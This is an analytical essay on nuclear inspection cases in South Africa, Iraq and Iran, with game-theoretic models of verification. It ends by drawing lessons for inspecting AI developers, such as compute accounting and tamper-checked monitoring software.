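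On 24 March 1993, twelve days after North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built nuclear bombs, and he offered inspectors open access. *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995), by Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos of the IAEA, describes the inspections that followed. The team used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much uranium it had produced, interviewed people who had worked on the bombs, and visited the sites where the bombs had been made and stored. The estimate matched the declared amount within the normal uncertainty for such a plant, and the team found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

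South Africa had shredded many of its weapons documents before de Klerk's speech but kept the records that tracked its uranium. Inspectors therefore settled their doubts mostly with records that would not help someone else build a bomb.

### Iraq's disclosures and why nobody believed them

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and tied relief from severe trade sanctions to its cooperation. Saddam Hussein's government secretly destroyed its weapons and also destroyed records that could have proved it. Pauly (2025), in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, uses recordings of Saddam's meetings to show that Iraq tried to admit only what it thought inspectors already knew. Officials feared that any new admission would bring more punishment. In August 1991 Saddam complained that the Americans had given Iraq "not even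 a piece of bread" in exchange for what it had given up.

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, describes how this trapped Iraq, since further revelations made an end to the sanctions less likely but continued denial also kept them in place. Iraq's leaders also struggled to control their own officials, some of whom feared angering Saddam by disclosing things, even with permission. Pauly accepts this but thinks it puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the US never convinced Iraq that full disclosure would end the sanctions. The evidence for his view is strong. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, publicly rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons.

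In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq didn't know what he would reveal, so it disclosed everything it thought he knew. An Iraqi agent hinted that inspectors should look at Kamil's chicken farm, where officials had just planted boxes of documents. Iraq also admitted loading biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had really been trying to disclose its programmes, and that major concealment had ended in 1995. At the time, though, Western governments mainly learned from the disclosures how well Iraq could deceive them.

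The disclosures also made people trust the inspectors less. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that Iraq still has weapons and that inspectors would find them 80% of the time. If they find nothing, its estimate falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. If it then learns that inspectors had missed a whole programme, and lowers its estimate of their detection rate to 30%, the same clean inspection leaves the chance of hidden weapons at about 41%. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that US intelligence agencies relied almost entirely on presumption when they concluded in 2002 that the programmes continued. They weren't surprised to find little direct evidence, because Iraq was good at hiding things.

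Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998 and readmitted them in late 2002 under threat of invasion. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy head of the UN inspections, had argued in *The Inevitable Failure of Inspections in Iraq* that inspectors should not be sent back. The US invaded in March 2003, and Duelfer later led the American survey that found no weapons stockpiles.

Failed inspections weren't the only cause of the 2003 Iraq War. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides historians into those who think the US invaded mainly because it feared Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it invaded to preserve and extend its dominance. If the second group is right, even a perfect inspection might not have prevented the invasion.

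### When the inspector learns where to strike

Coe and Vaynman argue instead that Iraq blocked the most intrusive inspections because the US could use what inspectors saw to overthrow Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also organised his bodyguards. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while it was supporting plots against him. Pauly thinks this explanation fits the late 1990s better than the early years, when Saddam's advisers were still discussing how to get the sanctions lifted.

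In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and another can inspect it, attack it or start arming too. Each period the two divide something worth 1. The inspected state can invest k in arming, which succeeds with probability λ, and the inspector detects the attempt with probability τ. The deal saves the two sides a total of S compared with what they would get if it broke down, and a successful armer improves its position by G. With δ as the weight on the next period, the inspected state complies only if

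δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

To meet the transparency requirement, a deal must ensure that the inspected state can lose more by getting caught than it expects to gain by cheating. The deal must also be secure, which means that inspection can't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack.

In an invented example, δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2 and k is 0.1. Conflict would give the inspecting state 6 and the other 2, out of a possible 10, while a newly armed state could get 7. So S is 2 and G is 5, and if inspections reveal nothing except cheating, a detection rate of 31% is enough. Now suppose inspection also exposes military secrets, which shift c × τ from the inspected state's prospects in a conflict to the inspector's:

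| Secrets exposed | Detection needed for compliance | Highest detection that is still safe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (c = 0) | 31% | No limit | Deal possible |
| Some (c = 2) | 41% | 56% | Deal possible |
| Many (c = 3) | 49% | 37% | No deal |

In the last row, both sides would gain from a deal but can't find a level of inspection that works. Coe and Vaynman prove that without such exposure, some level always works, however tempting it is to cheat. They assume that inspections themselves cost nothing and never produce false alarms.

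The theory also explains some successes. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. In the early 1980s the US proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile plants, then realised it couldn't accept the same terms itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles used a narrower method. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

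Coe and Vaynman's claim that enough inspectors would have prevented the Iraq war is less convincing. It holds only if the US would have accepted a clean inspection result, and Albright's statement suggests it would not have.

### When doubt replaces a weapon

Inspection can also fail because an honest state doesn't want to prove that it is unarmed. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power that may attack a small one. The small power can pay for a weapons programme that might not succeed. If it then lets in inspectors, they can show with perfect reliability whether it is armed, but not whether it is a "crazy" type that might give weapons to terrorists. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack an unarmed state, a hawk that attacks even an armed one, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the other side is probably unarmed.

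In an invented example, a small power loses 1 unit by running an arms programme, which succeeds half the time. It loses 5 units if attacked while unarmed and 1 if attacked while armed. If inspectors reveal everything, the chance of attack is 60% for an unarmed state and 20% for an armed one. The small power's expected loss is then 0.6 × 5 = 3 units if it stays unarmed and 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 units if it pursues the programme, so it tries to arm.

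Without inspections, the big power can't tell whether the programme succeeded, so it is equally likely to attack either way. The programme then saves the small power 0.5 × 4 = 2 if it is attacked, which justifies the cost only if the chance of attack is above 50%. The small power can't always stay unarmed, since opportunists would then attack, but it arms only often enough to keep them unsure. Baliga and Sjöström show that if weapons are expensive enough, every type of big power gains more from this reduction in arming than it would from full disclosure. If weapons are cheap, the small power probably arms anyway, and opportunists prefer inspections.

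Secrecy can also hurt the small power, because an opportunist may attack an armed state by mistake. The big power can sometimes help by saying what it wants. Opportunists demand inspections, while doves and hawks send a conciliatory message that discourages arming. This works only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves for the small power to believe the message.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate their model with Saddam, citing a report that he refused to remove all doubt about his weapons because doing so might encourage an attack. In later research, Pauly found no new evidence that Saddam was pretending to have weapons to deter Iran, Israel or his own people, and Coe and Vaynman cite a study that found evidence against the idea that he was bluffing Iran. Baliga and Sjöström's model may still describe other states, but Iraq is now a doubtful example.

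### Iran from the 2015 agreement to November 2026

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its uranium enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. In December of that year the IAEA reported that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until 2003, and its board closed the inquiry although some questions remained. As in North Korea, the parties put future activity ahead of a full account of the past.

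The inspections in Iran concentrated on civilian plants. Coe and Vaynman defend this choice, arguing that easy access to military bases would have shown the US what to bomb as well as whether Iran was complying. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but in 2018 the US left the agreement and restored its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the following year and cut back inspections in 2021. Inspectors also found traces of uranium at places Iran hadn't declared.

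On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan the same day, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the inspectors never reached the site. The US bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the agency's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

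Within a week of the American strikes, Iran's foreign minister accused the head of the IAEA of malicious intent for asking to visit the bombed sites, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*. A visit would show what had happened to the uranium, but it could also help an attacker learn what had survived, so Iran had a reason to refuse whether or not it was hiding a weapons programme.

Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the agency's latest report, records an attempt to resume inspections. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. Inspectors visited some undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution on its nuclear programme. A new war began on 28 February 2026, and the board referred Iran to the Security Council that September.

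The IAEA said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it couldn't conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. It lacked the evidence to do so, which doesn't show that Iran is building a bomb. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, an AFP report, says inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant, in September. The agency now proposes "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, which amounts to staged access. The published extracts give no date for the inspectors' return.

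Doubt about the uranium hasn't protected Iran from attack. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state goes from unarmed to armed in a single step, but they note that a state partway through a weapons programme may be especially vulnerable. Iran, with a large stock of uranium and no known bomb, fits that description.

### What carries over to AI developers

Developers also have secrets that are hard to separate from the evidence inspectors need, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's November assessment showed. Revealing security details is the closest parallel to military exposure, because the same description of a developer's security system that helps an evaluator test it can help a thief get past it.

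Software modeled on the missile-factory sensor could reduce the problem. Installed inside a developer's systems, it could show an inspector whether a monitor was running throughout a training run, without revealing the code or the data. Someone would have to check that the developer hadn't tampered with the software, and such a narrow tool can't find problems that nobody thought to check for. Coe and Vaynman suggest another remedy, a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the state complied. METR comes close to this role, but the arrangement works only if the developer trusts the third party to keep secrets and the regulator trusts its verdict.

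South Africa's example is harder to follow with AI because developers can duplicate model weights. Enriched uranium comes from a large plant that leaves records and physical traces, and a missing kilogram leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas copying weights removes nothing from the original. An inspector could still account for computing power. If a developer runs 100,000 chips for 30 days, it uses 3 million chip-days. If its declared work explains 2.7 million, the remaining 300,000 would be enough to run 10,000 chips for the whole period. This accounting might reveal a hidden training run, but not a stolen or secretly copied model.

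Domestic law makes a developer's position both weaker and safer than a state's. A company can't give three months' notice and leave its country's legal system, as North Korea tried to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a court can order it to preserve records it would rather destroy. But a court can also hold a regulator to a statute or contract that limits the use of findings, whereas Saddam had no court that could make the US lift sanctions. Developers also have less to lose, since a lawsuit or a suspended product may cost billions but doesn't threaten anyone's life. Confidential access should therefore be easier to arrange for AI than it was in Iraq, provided governments write limits on the use of findings into law.

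### Whether four cases can establish a rule

These four cases can't show how often inspections succeed, because they are famous for something going wrong or for a state doing something extraordinary. The IAEA applies safeguards in more than 180 states, and most of its inspections never make the news. Even if these four were a random sample and two had ended well, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%.

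The cases also differ in too many ways at once:

| | Did it still want weapons? | Did it fear attack? | Could inspectors check its past? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Probably | Yes | Partly | Eight-year freeze, then expulsion |
| South Africa | No | Much less than before | Yes, from records | Cooperation |
| Iraq | Planned to resume after sanctions | Yes | Partly, after destroying records | War |
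| Iran | Disputed | Yes | Partly | Three years under the agreement, later war |

South Africa differs from the others in every column, so its success could have come from good records, safety from attack or a sincere decision to disarm. It also had a new president and was about to end white rule. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that political changes at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. Such changes could also explain South Africa's openness, and they have little to do with how inspectors behaved.

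A few cases can still disprove a general claim. South Africa and North Korea both had a mismatch in their nuclear accounts, but only North Korea's led to confrontation, so a mismatch isn't enough by itself to cause one. Iraq made major disclosures in 1995 and gained little trust, so disclosure doesn't always build trust.

Coe and Vaynman have somewhat better evidence for their trade-off. They deliberately chose settings that varied in period, weapons and type of state, and included both successful and failed agreements. They point out that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows the settings were important, but not how often the trade-off prevented a deal. To find that out, someone would have to examine a full list of attempted agreements, including the many that attracted no attention.
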